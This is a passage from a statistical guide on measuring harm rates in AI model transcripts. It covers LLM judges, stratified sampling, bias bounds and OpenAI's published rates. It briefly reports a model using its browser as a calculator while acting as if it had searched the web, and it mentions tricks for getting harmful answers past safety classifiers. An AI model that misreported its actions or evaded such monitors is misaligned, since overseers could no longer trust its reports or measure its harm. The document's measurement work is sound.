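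A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it evaluates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The difference $r-f$ was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mistake in the error rates by about 11. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. A developer comparing the harm rates of an old and a new model should therefore validate the labels on each. Fiedler also finds that PPI++, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, works better with a poor judge than the Rogan–Gladen correction does.

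Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Alarms to Probabilities*, faced a problem close to the developer's when they audited a system that detects faults in refrigerator compressors by sound. A reviewer checked samples of units with and without an alarm, and called 26 of the 195 units without one (13.3%) faulty. To measure the reviewer's reliability, the researchers prepared a blind test of 50 difficult recordings, half of them from compressors with deliberately planted faults. Excluding answers of "undecidable", the reviewer caught 19 of 21 faulty units but also called 11 of 19 normal ones faulty.

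The reviewer called only 13.3% of the units without alarms faulty, so the false positive rate for those units could not have been 58%. Feng and colleagues assumed a rate of 5% to 10% instead, which lowered the estimated faulty share to between 4% and 10%. The direction of the correction is credible, but its size depends on the assumed rate because the blind test covered only hard cases.

### Reviewers who see the flag

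Reviewers who know that a transcript is unflagged may read it less carefully. If they miss half the harm in the unflagged stratum, the estimate falls to about 0.25%, and the classifier appears to catch a larger share of the harm than it does.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this kind of influence, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. People who saw a language model's suggested labels worked no faster, but they moved their labels toward the suggestions. When the researchers used these labels to grade the model, its F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. So if a developer validates a judge with reviewers who can see its verdicts, the measured error rates will be too low and the correction will be too small.

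Reviewers should therefore be blind to the judge's verdict as well as to the flag. In the dataset project *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators see a model's answer only after recording their own. This keeps the first label independent and still allows the model to catch oversights, which it sometimes did. For a harm rate, a second blind reviewer should settle disagreements between the first reviewer and the judge, so that the verdict doesn't influence the final label.

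### Judges that miss what the classifier missed

A model judge's mistakes can depend on the flag even if the judge isn't given the flag. If the judge and the classifier were trained on similar data, both may miss harm written in slang or in a less common language. The judge then tends to miss the harmful transcripts left in the unflagged stratum.

Suppose the judge catches 95% of the harm in flagged transcripts but only 20% in unflagged ones, and never labels a harmless transcript harmful. The weighted estimate then averages 0.210%. If the developer measures recall only on flagged transcripts, where harm is easy to find, and divides the estimate by 0.95, the result is 0.221%, still about a quarter too low. A single correction works only if the labeler has the same error rates on flagged and unflagged transcripts.

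*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one may therefore not remove the errors they share, and neither may using another kind of judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", a different type of automated judge. Feng and colleagues saw a similar effect with fault detectors. When two detectors that both respond to sudden bursts of noise agreed, the reviewer confirmed a fault 21% of the time, compared with 40% for a third detector on its own.

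Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared, internally consistent errors leave no contradiction to detect. *Lumen-bench* reports that three judges from different companies gave the same verdict on 91.1% of 607 responses, but cautions that this doesn't rule out correlated errors.

### Second readings and planted transcripts

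Having a second person read every item that the first reader marked harmful in the unflagged stratum takes little time, since there are only a few each week. Suppose the true rate in that stratum is 0.1%, and each reader has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. One reading gives a measured rate of about 0.19%. If the second reader independently catches 90% of the harm and repeats a fifth of the first reader's false positives, counting only the items both marked harmful lowers the measured rate to about 0.10%. This is close to the true rate partly because two errors happen to offset each other, as the readers together miss 19% of the harm but still count some harmless items. If both readers misunderstand the policy in the same way, the second reading won't correct the resulting errors.

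Mixing the finds with other transcripts also keeps the second reader from knowing what the first decided. A panel is another option. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three human reviewers in one policy area had a recall 3.3 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's, and a false positive rate 1.9 points lower.

Second readings provide little information about harm that reviewers miss in the unflagged stratum. With 90% recall, reviewers miss a harmful transcript among the 1,000 unflagged ones only about once in ten weeks. The developer could instead use the factory's method, planting known harmful transcripts in the review queue and leaving them out of the estimate. This measures recall directly, but planted transcripts drawn from harm that someone has already caught may be easier to recognize than the harm that reviewers miss.

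### Checking a judge within each of its verdicts

With a model judge, the developer can avoid assumptions about recall and false positives by using the judge's verdict in place of the classifier's flag in the stratified estimate. People label a random sample of the transcripts that the judge called harmful and a random sample of those it called harmless. The developer then weights the harmful share of each sample by the fraction of all transcripts that received that verdict, and adds the two.

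The *Lumen-bench* correction described earlier used this approach. It covered responses in which a model made a substantive tool call after a harmful request. The first two verdicts in the table count as harmful.

| Judge's verdict | Share of responses | Checked by a human | Found harmful | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complied | 86.19% | 24 | 21 | 75.4 |
| Objected but acted anyway | 8.57% | 21 | 17 | 6.9 |
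| Used the tool defensively | 4.07% | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 1.17% | 13 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100% | 83 | 40 | 82.5 |

The human check is good evidence that the judge overcounts harm, but weak evidence of how much. Three responses that the judge marked as complying and the human labeled harmless lower the estimate by 10.8 points, which is most of the drop from the judge's 94.76% to the weighted 82.53%. Each checked response in that row stands for about 600 others, so changing one label would move the result by 3.6 points. The 95% interval is therefore wide, from 69.39% to 92.90%, and it doesn't account for mistakes by the one person who did the labeling, a member of the research team.

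The same 83 labels show why the Rogan–Gladen correction needs weights here. In the checked sample, the judge caught 38 of 40 harmful responses and mislabeled 7 of 43 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 16%. With these unweighted rates, the formula gives a harmful share of 99.7%, which is further from the human labels than the judge's uncorrected figure. When the sample is weighted to match all the responses, the false positive rate is 71%, recall is 99.8%, and the formula gives 82.5%, as in the table.

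In a second example, Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, had a language model label 2,977 police incident logs. People then checked 250 text segments chosen from across the model's labels. The correction lowered the estimated share of incidents with signs of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%, and of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%. The model had treated almost any mention of someone being away from home, such as a hotel stay, as a sign of homelessness. However, the reviewers could see the model's label when they judged whether it was right, so they may have agreed with it too often.

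This method requires more human review when harm is rare. In *Lumen-bench*, about 5% of the responses had harmless verdicts, so a few missed cases among them could hardly affect the total. In ordinary traffic, almost every transcript has a harmless verdict. People have to read a large random sample of those transcripts, and a single harmful one in the sample will again dominate the estimate.

### A corrected average can still hide a false trend

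Even after the overall rate is corrected, the labels can still give wrong answers to other questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. With each level of reply, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points in the human labels but rose by 0.93 points in Claude Haiku 5.5's labels. Correcting for the model's validated error rates increased this false rise to 2.02 points.

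The model tended to treat the word "you" as a sign of hostility. It wrongly labeled as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments without that word and 51% of those that used it four or more times. Deeper replies address someone more often, so they had more false positives. To correct a trend, the analyst divides the measured slope by $r-f$. This works if the error rates are the same at every depth, because the errors then only flatten the trend. If the error rates rise with depth, the errors produce part of the measured slope, and the division enlarges that part too. Across 471 combinations of labeler, dataset and trend, the median coverage of the corrected 95% intervals was 0%.

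These results concern trends, and the correction remains valid for an overall rate if the error rates are averages for the same traffic. But a developer who tracks harm from month to month is also measuring a trend. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless short conversations and 0.5% of harmless long ones as harmful. If long conversations grow from 10% to 20% of the traffic and the developer keeps using the old average error rate, the corrected harm rate rises to 0.34% even if the true rate stays at 0.3%.

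The mistake about "you" may not carry over to AI transcripts, since Haiku did not make it overall in a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. But the developer could miss a similar mistake, because a judge's overall agreement with human labels doesn't show whether its mistakes follow the trend. Yue and Vance select comments for human labeling with known probabilities, favoring those that most affect the trend, and use the labels to correct the model's predictions. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the false rise. The earlier advice to correct each language separately also applies to months, topics and conversation lengths.

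## What can be said when unflagged transcripts went unreviewed or sampling odds are unknown

Every estimate so far has relied on reviewers reading some unflagged transcripts, but some projects never review any. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors at Microsoft for eight AI behaviors that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious, and ran them on several existing sets of conversations. People then checked some of the flagged responses, but no representative sample of the rest. These checks can show how often a flag is right, but Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can't be used to estimate recall or how common the behaviors are.

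Suppose the developer in the running example had done the same. Reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 flagged transcripts, found 200 harmful, and read none of the 990,000 unflagged ones.

### No weight can replace a stratum that nobody sampled

If no unflagged transcripts were reviewed, the weight for each would be 990,000 divided by zero, and there would be no labels to apply it to. The developer could instead raise the weight of each reviewed flagged transcript from 10 to 1,000, so that the weights add up to a million. This assumes that unflagged transcripts are harmful as often as flagged ones, and it gives an estimated harm rate of 20%. Keeping the weight at 10 and dividing by a million assumes that every unflagged transcript is harmless, and it gives 0.2%. The reviews provide no reason to prefer either figure, or any figure in between.

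If $p_U$ is the share of unflagged transcripts that are harmful, the harm rate is

$$R = 0.01 \times 20\% + 0.99\,p_U .$$

Since $p_U$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the data alone allow any harm rate from 0.20% to 99.2%. Reading all 10,000 flagged transcripts would replace the 20% estimate with the exact harm rate among them, but the range would still be 99 percentage points wide, because 99% of the traffic is unflagged.

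*Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1989) considers studies that observe an outcome only for a selected group. If the outcome's possible values have known limits, it is easy to calculate limits on the population average. This applies directly to harm labels, which are always 0 or 1. Manski later developed this approach into a general method, *partial identification*, which reports the range that the data and stated assumptions allow instead of a single number. In the introduction to *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), he writes that "inference always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process".

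Manski and Molinari (2020) applied the method to Illinois in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By April 6, 2020, the state had tested about 0.5% of its population, mostly people with symptoms or known contacts. Even with a perfect test, the range of possible infection rates would have been at least 99.5 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari narrowed it by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. The same assumption about unflagged transcripts seems safe for any classifier that does better than chance, and it limits the harm rate in the running example to between 0.2% and 20%. This range is much narrower, but its upper end is still about 67 times the example's true rate.

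Stronger assumptions narrow the range further, but they can partly determine the answer before any data are collected. Manski and Molinari also assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative test results were wrong, and their range for Illinois was 0.1% to 51.7%. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, points out that under this assumption no data could bring the upper limit below 40%. If 10% of tests are positive, the assumption also implies that the test catches only 22% to 53% of infections, whereas Stoye considers 70% to 95% plausible.

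A developer can run the same kind of check. Assuming that between 0.05% and 0.2% of unflagged transcripts are harmful gives a harm rate of 0.25% to 0.40%. That range is narrow almost entirely because of the assumption, which also implies that the classifier's recall is between 50% and 80%. If the developer has no reason to believe the recall is in that range, the harm rate estimate is unsupported too.

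### Borrowing recall from a validation set

If the developer knows the classifier's recall $r$, the harm rate follows from the flagged stratum alone:

$$R = \frac{0.01 \times 20\%}{r} .$$

With the example's true recall of 67%, this gives the correct 0.299%. But the developer can't measure recall on this week's traffic without reviewing unflagged transcripts, so it has to take the figure from elsewhere, usually a validation set. If recall on the validation set is 90%, the estimate is 0.222%, about a quarter too low. Validation sets tend to contain harm that somebody has already noticed, which is often the kind a classifier catches.

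A recall figure may also describe only one part of the system. Akpinar and colleagues use a classifier to select responses and a language model to judge them. They set the classifier's thresholds to catch at least 90% of the cases of each behavior in the development data. On other labeled data, the whole system caught 76% on average, partly because the judge also misses cases.

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations shows how much a recall correction can depend on assumptions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened 1,499,397 randomly drawn conversations and removed those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the 110,233 (7.35%) that passed. About 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the full sample, were rated as having severe potential for distorting a user's grasp of reality. That count excludes any such conversations that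 the screen removed.

Sharma and colleagues say that the screener keeps almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating. In the test behind this figure, described in an appendix, they ran the screener and Opus on 5,000 conversations from user feedback data, where people give a reply a thumbs up or down. The screener dropped 12.07% of the conversations in which Opus found anything moderate or severe. It dropped 11.70% when they counted only the potential for distortion itself and left out factors such as emotional attachment, which may make distortion more likely.

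Dividing 0.076% by the remaining 88.3% gives 0.086%, or about 150 more conversations. This correction assumes that the screener works as well on ordinary traffic as on conversations with user feedback. The two kinds of traffic clearly differ, since the screener passed 21.6% of the feedback conversations, about three times the share in the random sample. If its recall on ordinary traffic were only 60%, the corrected rate would be 0.127%.

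The correction also applies one recall figure, 88.3%, to moderate and severe cases of every kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues found that the screener dropped fewer of the more serious cases, so this figure may be too low for severe ones. The test measures agreement with Opus rather than with people. A human labeler rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time. Those conversations also came from the feedback data, and the researchers had chosen them to include more severe cases than usual.

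A direct check would have required Opus to rate only about 3% more conversations. For the true rate of severe cases to be twice the reported one, about one in 1,200 of the screened-out conversations would have to be severe. If Opus had rated a random 3,700 of the screened-out conversations and found no severe cases, a rate that high would have been very unlikely by the rule of three.

### Comparing two classifiers

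Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch have marks. A developer can use this method, called *capture–recapture*, with two classifiers. Suppose classifier A flags 2,000 of the week's harmful transcripts and classifier B flags 1,500, with 1,000 flagged by both. Reviewers have confirmed the harm in each transcript, so these counts exclude false alarms.

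| | B flagged | B did not flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| A flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A did not flag | 500 | unknown |

A caught 1,000 of the 1,500 harmful transcripts that B caught, or two thirds. If A also caught two thirds of all the others, the total is

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 1{,}500}{1{,}000} = 3{,}000 .$$

The two classifiers found 2,500 different harmful transcripts, so the estimate implies that both missed another 500.

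The calculation assumes that A is no more likely to catch a harmful transcript that B caught than one that B missed. Suppose the week contains 5,000 harmful transcripts. Of these, 3,000 use explicit language, and A catches two thirds of them and B half, independently. The other 2,000 use slang that neither classifier recognizes. The three known numbers in the table stay the same, so the estimate is still 3,000, which covers only the explicit transcripts. The estimate would be the same if there were 20,000 harmful transcripts in slang, because their number doesn't affect the data.

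An odds ratio $\theta$ can describe how strongly the two classifiers' catches are related. It is 1 if they are independent and higher if both tend to catch the same transcripts. The number that both miss is then

$$\theta \times \frac{1{,}000 \times 500}{1{,}000} = 500\,\theta .$$

With $\theta = 1$ the total is 3,000, and with $\theta = 5$ it is 5,000. The developer can't estimate $\theta$ from these counts, because that would require the unknown number in the table.

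For language models, $\theta$ is more likely to be above 1. In Koomullil's study of tax filings, three models all made the same mistake far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. If $\theta$ is at least 1, then 3,000 is a minimum. Without any assumption about $\theta$, the minimum is the 2,500 that the classifiers found. Capture–recapture can therefore show that a classifier misses a lot of harm, but not that two classifiers together miss only a little.

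### Carrying a calibration curve to other data

The developer might instead estimate the harm rate from the classifier's scores. A *calibration curve* gives the share of transcripts at each score that are actually harmful. Taking the curve's value at each transcript's score and averaging over all transcripts gives the estimate.

If reviewers have read only flagged transcripts, they can estimate how the harm rate varies with classifier score only above the threshold, and they have to guess the rest of the curve. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and 1% of transcripts are flagged. Half of the flagged transcripts score about 0.9, and 30% of those are harmful, while the other half score about 0.7, and 10% of those are harmful. Unflagged transcripts score about 0.1. The following three curves all fit the reviewed transcripts perfectly but give different overall harm rates. A straight line reaches zero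 at the threshold, so it implies no missed harm and an overall rate of 0.20%. An S-shaped logistic curve implies that 0.19% of unflagged transcripts are harmful, for a total of 0.39%. A curve that levels off at 1% below the threshold gives a total of 1.19%.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, avoid this problem by labeling items from the whole range of scores. They study what happens when a researcher then applies the results to a different dataset without collecting new labels, which requires assuming that something stayed the same. The researcher could assume that the calibration curve did, so that a given score means the same chance of harm in both datasets. Another option is to assume that the distribution of scores among harmful items is unchanged, as is the distribution among harmless items.

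These assumptions can lead to very different estimates, even though they sound alike. Suppose the developer reviews both strata one week and finds harm rates of 20% among flagged transcripts and 0.1% among unflagged ones. The next week, the developer counts the flags but reviews no transcripts. The table shows the estimated overall harm rate for the second week, assuming either that the harm rate in each stratum stayed the same (a stable calibration curve) or that the classifier's recall and false positive rate did.

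| Flagged in the second week | Same harm rate in each stratum | Same recall and false positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 0.26% | slightly below zero |
| 10,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 20,000 | 0.50% | 1.81% |

If the number of flags doubles, harm has risen by two thirds if the curve stayed fixed, or become six times as common if the distribution of scores within each class stayed fixed. Wu and Resnick describe the same pattern, in which the first assumption makes the estimate change less than the scores do and the second makes it change more, sometimes all the way to 0% or 100%.

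In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, 20% of the items in the original dataset were positive, compared with 60% in the new one, and the scores within each class had the same distribution in both. Applying the original calibration curve to the new dataset gave an estimate of 52.63% with a strong classifier but only 23.91% with a weak one. The curve was wrong for the new data because the probability that an item with a given score is positive depends on how common positives are. For example, an item whose score is equally common in both classes has a 20% chance of being positive in the original dataset and a 60% chance in the new one. The weak classifier's 95% interval, 22.57% to 25.72%, did not reflect this error. In the opposite simulation, the calibration curve was stable, and wrongly assuming that the score distributions within each class were stable gave an estimate of 97.97% with a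 weak classifier when the true figure was 33.38%.

They also estimated how many comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube were toxic in each week of 2022. Crowdworkers had labeled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, and the scores came from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The choice of assumption changed the results far more than sampling error. Late in the year, it determined whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic. The calibration curves differed between the platforms, and in May 2022 Perspective API began giving many comments much lower scores. Because Wu and Resnick still had the labeled comments, they could score them again and fit new curves. A developer who saves labeled transcripts can do the same whenever the classifier changes.

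For harm in transcripts, a stable curve is perhaps the more natural assumption, because the label depends on what the text says. But Wu and Resnick warn that the curve can still shift if the mix of texts behind a given score changes. A new trick for getting harmful answers past the classifier would change that mix by adding harmful transcripts among the low scores. Wu and Resnick recommend labeling a second sample from the new data to see which assumption held. For a single dataset, they consider the classifier useful mainly for choosing which items to label.

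### Samples selected at unknown odds

Some developers have many reviewed transcripts, including unflagged ones, but no record of how anyone chose them. Suppose the developer in the running example still has the 2,000 reviewed transcripts, 201 of them harmful, but has lost the flags and the sampling plan.

Stoye's method gives a range for such cases. It uses a number $\kappa$, the odds that a harmful transcript went to review divided by the odds for a harmless one. If reviewers read a share $\tau$ of the traffic, found a share $\gamma$ of it harmful and made no mistakes, the harm rate is

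$$R = \gamma\,\frac{1 + (\kappa-1)\,\tau\,(1-\gamma)}{\kappa(1-\gamma) + \gamma} .$$

Here $\tau$ is 0.2% and $\gamma$ is 10.05%.

| Odds ratio $\kappa$ | Harm rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.05% |
| 10 | 1.12% |
| 40 | 0.30% |
| 100 | 0.13% |
| No limit | 0.02% |

In the running example, $\kappa$ is about 40. A developer who knew only that it was between 10 and 100 would have to report the harm rate as a range from 0.13% to 1.12%. In Stoye's application, assuming only that infected people were at least as likely to be tested as others was enough to show that COVID-19 was deadlier than influenza in Italy by mid-April 2020. Stoye notes that narrower limits on $\kappa$ give tighter bounds but are less credible.

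A selected sample might still be useful for tracking trends if the selection distorts every month's figure in the same way. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on this from OpenAI, which tests each model before release on the challenging prompts described earlier. They compared these tests with *deployment simulation*, in which the new model writes the next reply in a uniform sample of conversations with its predecessor. They checked whether each method correctly predicted which kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common after each of three releases.

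In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the uniform sample correctly predicted the direction 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times, barely better than guessing. Thirteen cases are not many, but the uniform sample was right in all five where the methods disagreed. Three of those five concerned extremism. No model failed on any extremism prompt, so the tests showed no change, while the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. When smaller changes are included, the uniform sample's advantage shrinks, with 20 correct predictions out of 27 compared with 16 for the challenging prompts.

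Williams and colleagues also tried to convert the challenging-prompt results into real rates. For each category, they fitted a line relating the logarithms of the two rates for three earlier models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's real rate. The uniform sample's prediction was closer than the conversion's in six of nine categories. The conversion missed by the largest factors in the two categories where GPT-5.4 never failed on the prompts. It predicted 0.1 cases per 100,000 replies for extremism and 0.7 for help with non-violent wrongdoing, but the real rates were 4.6 and 11.4. The conversion also can't replace random sampling, because the earlier models' real rates came from uniform samples of traffic.

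A simulation can misestimate rates even with uniform sampling. For one misbehavior, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, the real rate was 21 times the simulated rate. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the simulated and real environments.

### Estimating the selection probabilities

When the inclusion probabilities are unknown, the developer can try to estimate them from the logs, which show whether each transcript was reviewed, along with its length, language, topic and score. The developer fits a model that predicts the chance of review from these features, then weights each reviewed transcript by one divided by its predicted chance. This works if transcripts with the same recorded features had the same chance of review whether or not they were harmful.

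That is plausible if the selection followed a rule based on logged information. If reviewers worked through the newest transcripts each day until they ran out of time, the time of day explains which transcripts were reviewed, and the developer can weight each hour separately, provided reviewers reached some transcripts from every hour.

The assumption that selection depended only on recorded features is much less plausible if people picked transcripts by looking at them. For example, reviewers might skim the unflagged transcripts and pick about 1,000 that caught their eye, making harmful transcripts ten times as likely to be chosen as harmless ones. If the recorded features don't reflect what caught their eye, the model gives every unflagged transcript the same 1 in 990 chance of selection. Reviewers find about ten harmful transcripts instead of one, each counts for 990, and the estimated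 harm rate is about 1.2% instead of 0.299%. Comparing lengths, languages and topics would not reveal the error, because the reviewed transcripts match the rest on all of them.

Estimated probabilities also cannot help with a stratum that nobody reviewed, because it has no labels to weight. A developer who must rely on them should at least report how the estimated harm rate changes across several values of $\kappa$, where $\kappa$ now measures how strongly harm affected selection among transcripts with the same features.

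### Reviewing a small random sample of unflagged transcripts

All these methods assume something that reviewers could observe by reading unflagged transcripts. Even a small random sample of them greatly narrows the range. The table assumes that 20% of flagged transcripts are harmful and that reviewers find no harm in the unflagged sample. Its limits are one-sided, at the 95% level.

| Unflagged transcripts reviewed | Upper limit for the harm rate |
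|---:|---:|
| 0 | 99.2% |
| 100 | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 0.30% |

Reviewing 100 unflagged transcripts lowers the upper limit on the harmful-output rate more than assuming that unflagged transcripts are no worse than flagged ones, which only lowered it to 20%. The developer has to choose the transcripts at random, but can do so weeks later if the logs still exist.

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that social media platforms should report their filters' recall, the share of toxic comments caught. Estimating recall requires people to label a sample of the comments that the filter left up. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei and colleagues built a filter that removes comments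 containing any of ten keywords and tested it on 1.7 million labeled comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

To reduce the labeling, they divided the remaining comments into strata using the scores of a separate classifier. They labeled a small pilot sample in each stratum and used the results to decide where to label more. When making this decision, they added one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless comment to each pilot, so that a stratum whose pilot had no toxic comments would still get more labels. In the best setups, this method needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample.

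Wei and colleagues also applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities, labeling 400 visible comments in each. Their classifier was trained on a different community, but they calculate that stratifying by its scores would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. They had no complete record of removed comments, so they assumed that every removal was correct, which makes their recall figures upper bounds. The figures ranged from 9.91% in r/politics to 83.62% in r/legaladvice, so using one community's recall for another could introduce an error of a factor of eight, even on the same platform.

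The reported confidence intervals look much too narrow. The estimate that 1.5% of visible comments in r/legaladvice are personal attacks rests on six comments out of 400, yet its interval is only 1.25% to 1.75%. The exact interval for a simple random sample with the same result is about 0.6% to 3.2%. This would put the bound on recall in r/legaladvice between about 72% and 94%, still far above the figure for r/politics.

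Personal attacks are also more common in these communities than harm is in the running example. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 randomly chosen items. A small sample of unflagged transcripts therefore can't give a precise harm rate, but it can rule out a very high one.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged transcripts can also test the classifier's recall, which the developer would otherwise have to assume. If recall were 90%, as the validation set in the earlier example suggested, 10,000 random unflagged transcripts would contain about two harmful ones on average. With the true recall of 67%, they would contain about ten.

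## Reporting a harm rate and judging a published one

A reader can recompute the developer's 0.299% from three numbers for each of the two strata: its size, the number of transcripts reviewed, and the number found harmful. Interpreting the rate requires more information, much of it about choices the developer made before the review began.

### What to publish with the rate

The table is a complete report for the running example. The exclusions, the classifier's version and the reviewers' error rates are new details added to complete the table.

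| Item | Entry for the week |
|---|---|
| Definition and unit | Transcripts with at least one reply that breaks the written harm policy, version 2 |
| Frame | 1,000,000 consumer transcripts; excludes 200,000 from enterprise customers |
| Stratum sizes | 10,000 flagged, 990,000 unflagged |
| Reviews | 1,000 random transcripts from each stratum, all completed |
| Found harmful | 200 flagged, 1 unflagged |
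| Classifier | Version 3, threshold 0.6, flags saved before the draw |
| Labeling | One human reviewer, blind to the flag; a second blind reading of the unflagged find and some other transcripts |
| Measured errors, unflagged stratum | Reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted harmful transcripts and mislabeled none of 3,000 harmless ones |
| Harm rate | 0.299%, with a 95% interval of 0.17% to 0.86% |
| Interval method | Exact 97.5% limits in each stratum, added together; chosen before review |

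The definition and the unit come first because no later entry makes sense without them. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the same 20 harmful replies gave a rate of 0.02% per message and up to 2% per user.

The size of each exclusion matters as much as what was excluded. If enterprise transcripts were harmful three times as often as consumer ones, the rate for all 1,200,000 transcripts would be about 0.40%, but a reader can't calculate this without knowing how many enterprise transcripts the developer left out.

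The developer has to report the numbers of reviews and harmful finds separately for each stratum. If the developer published only the rate and the total of 2,000 reviews, a reader would probably assume a simple random sample with six harmful transcripts and calculate an exact interval of 0.11% to 0.65%. Adding that reviewers found 201 harmful transcripts would mislead the reader further, because 201 finds in a random sample would determine the rate to within about 14% of its value, whereas a third of this estimate depends on one transcript.

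An auditor needs the classifier's version and threshold to confirm that the flags and the stratum sizes came from the same file, and a later reader needs them to understand why the interval became wider or narrower, though the calculation doesn't require them. A developer who worries that publishing the threshold would help people evade the classifier can instead publish a version label that changes whenever the threshold does.

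The interval covers only sampling error, so the developer should report the effect of reviewers' errors separately. By the rule of three, finding no mistakes among 3,000 harmless transcripts is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to 0.1%. The corrected harm rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.20% to 0.31%, as calculated earlier, and the developer should publish both figures next to the interval.

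The choice of interval method matters because the methods compared earlier gave upper limits from 0.49% to 0.86% for the same labels. With limits this far apart, "about 0.3%" is a better headline figure than 0.299%. The entries don't reveal what any user wrote, so privacy is not a good reason to omit them.

### OpenAI's estimates from October 2025

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, mentioned earlier, count users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) or of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%). They are not harm rates, because they include people in crisis who received a careful reply and leave out people who received dangerous advice about something else.

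Outsiders can't check these percentages because OpenAI's post does not include the sample size, the dates, the exclusions or an interval. They can only use them to estimate numbers of people. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) applied the 0.15% to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI had announced earlier that month, which gives 1.2 million people. The categories also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

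OpenAI warned that "even small differences in how we measure them" can significantly change the reported numbers. For example, if the true share were 0.05% and the detection system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000, the measured share would be about 0.15%. Two thirds of the flagged users, or roughly 800,000 people, would be false alarms.

In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It gives neither the system's *precision* (the share of flagged cases that are real) nor its recall. With both, a reader could convert the share of users flagged into an estimate of the true share:

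$$\text{true share} = \text{flagged share} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} .$$

If 0.15% is the uncorrected share, correcting for a precision of 50% and a recall of 80% would reduce it to 0.09%, while correcting for a precision of 90% and a recall of 50% would raise it to 0.27%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it made this kind of correction.

The same post gives figures for ChatGPT's replies only as relative changes. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced the rate of replies falling short of its standards by 65% for mental health, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. Without a rate from before or after the update, readers can't work out how common such replies still were. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of the relevant replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

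Test scores published the same day as an estimate from real traffic cannot replace it. On the difficult mental health cases in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of unsafe replies fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a reduction of 90%, while the estimated reduction in real traffic was 65%. The two measures use somewhat different standards, so they need not match, but a reader who applied the 90% figure to real traffic would have overestimated the improvement.

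The label was also uncertain. Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether replies in these areas were desirable. Because they were judging replies, their agreement rate doesn't measure how reliably the system identifies people in distress.

### OpenAI's production rates from 2026

The rates that Williams and colleagues published in 2026 do describe harmful outputs, and come with much more of the information on the list.

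| Item | October 2025 estimates | 2026 production rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Weekly users, messages | Assistant turns |
| Definition | Brief description | Brief description of each of 20 categories |
| Frame | Not given | Dates and exclusions, but not the share excluded |
| Selection | Not given | Uniform |
| Sample size | Not given | About 200,000 to 700,000 conversations per model |
| Labeler | Unnamed detection system | GPT-5 Thinking |
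| Labeler's error rates | Not given | Not given |
| Uncertainty | Not given | Standard errors in charts |

Because the sample was uniform, there are no strata or weights to report. The exclusions listed earlier are extensive and include Temporary Chats, enterprise customers and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data. The rates cover only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models. People who use Temporary Chats or keep their data private may be hiding something or may just value privacy. An outsider can't tell what their reasons are or how much traffic they account for, so the published rates can't be converted into a rate for ChatGPT as a whole.

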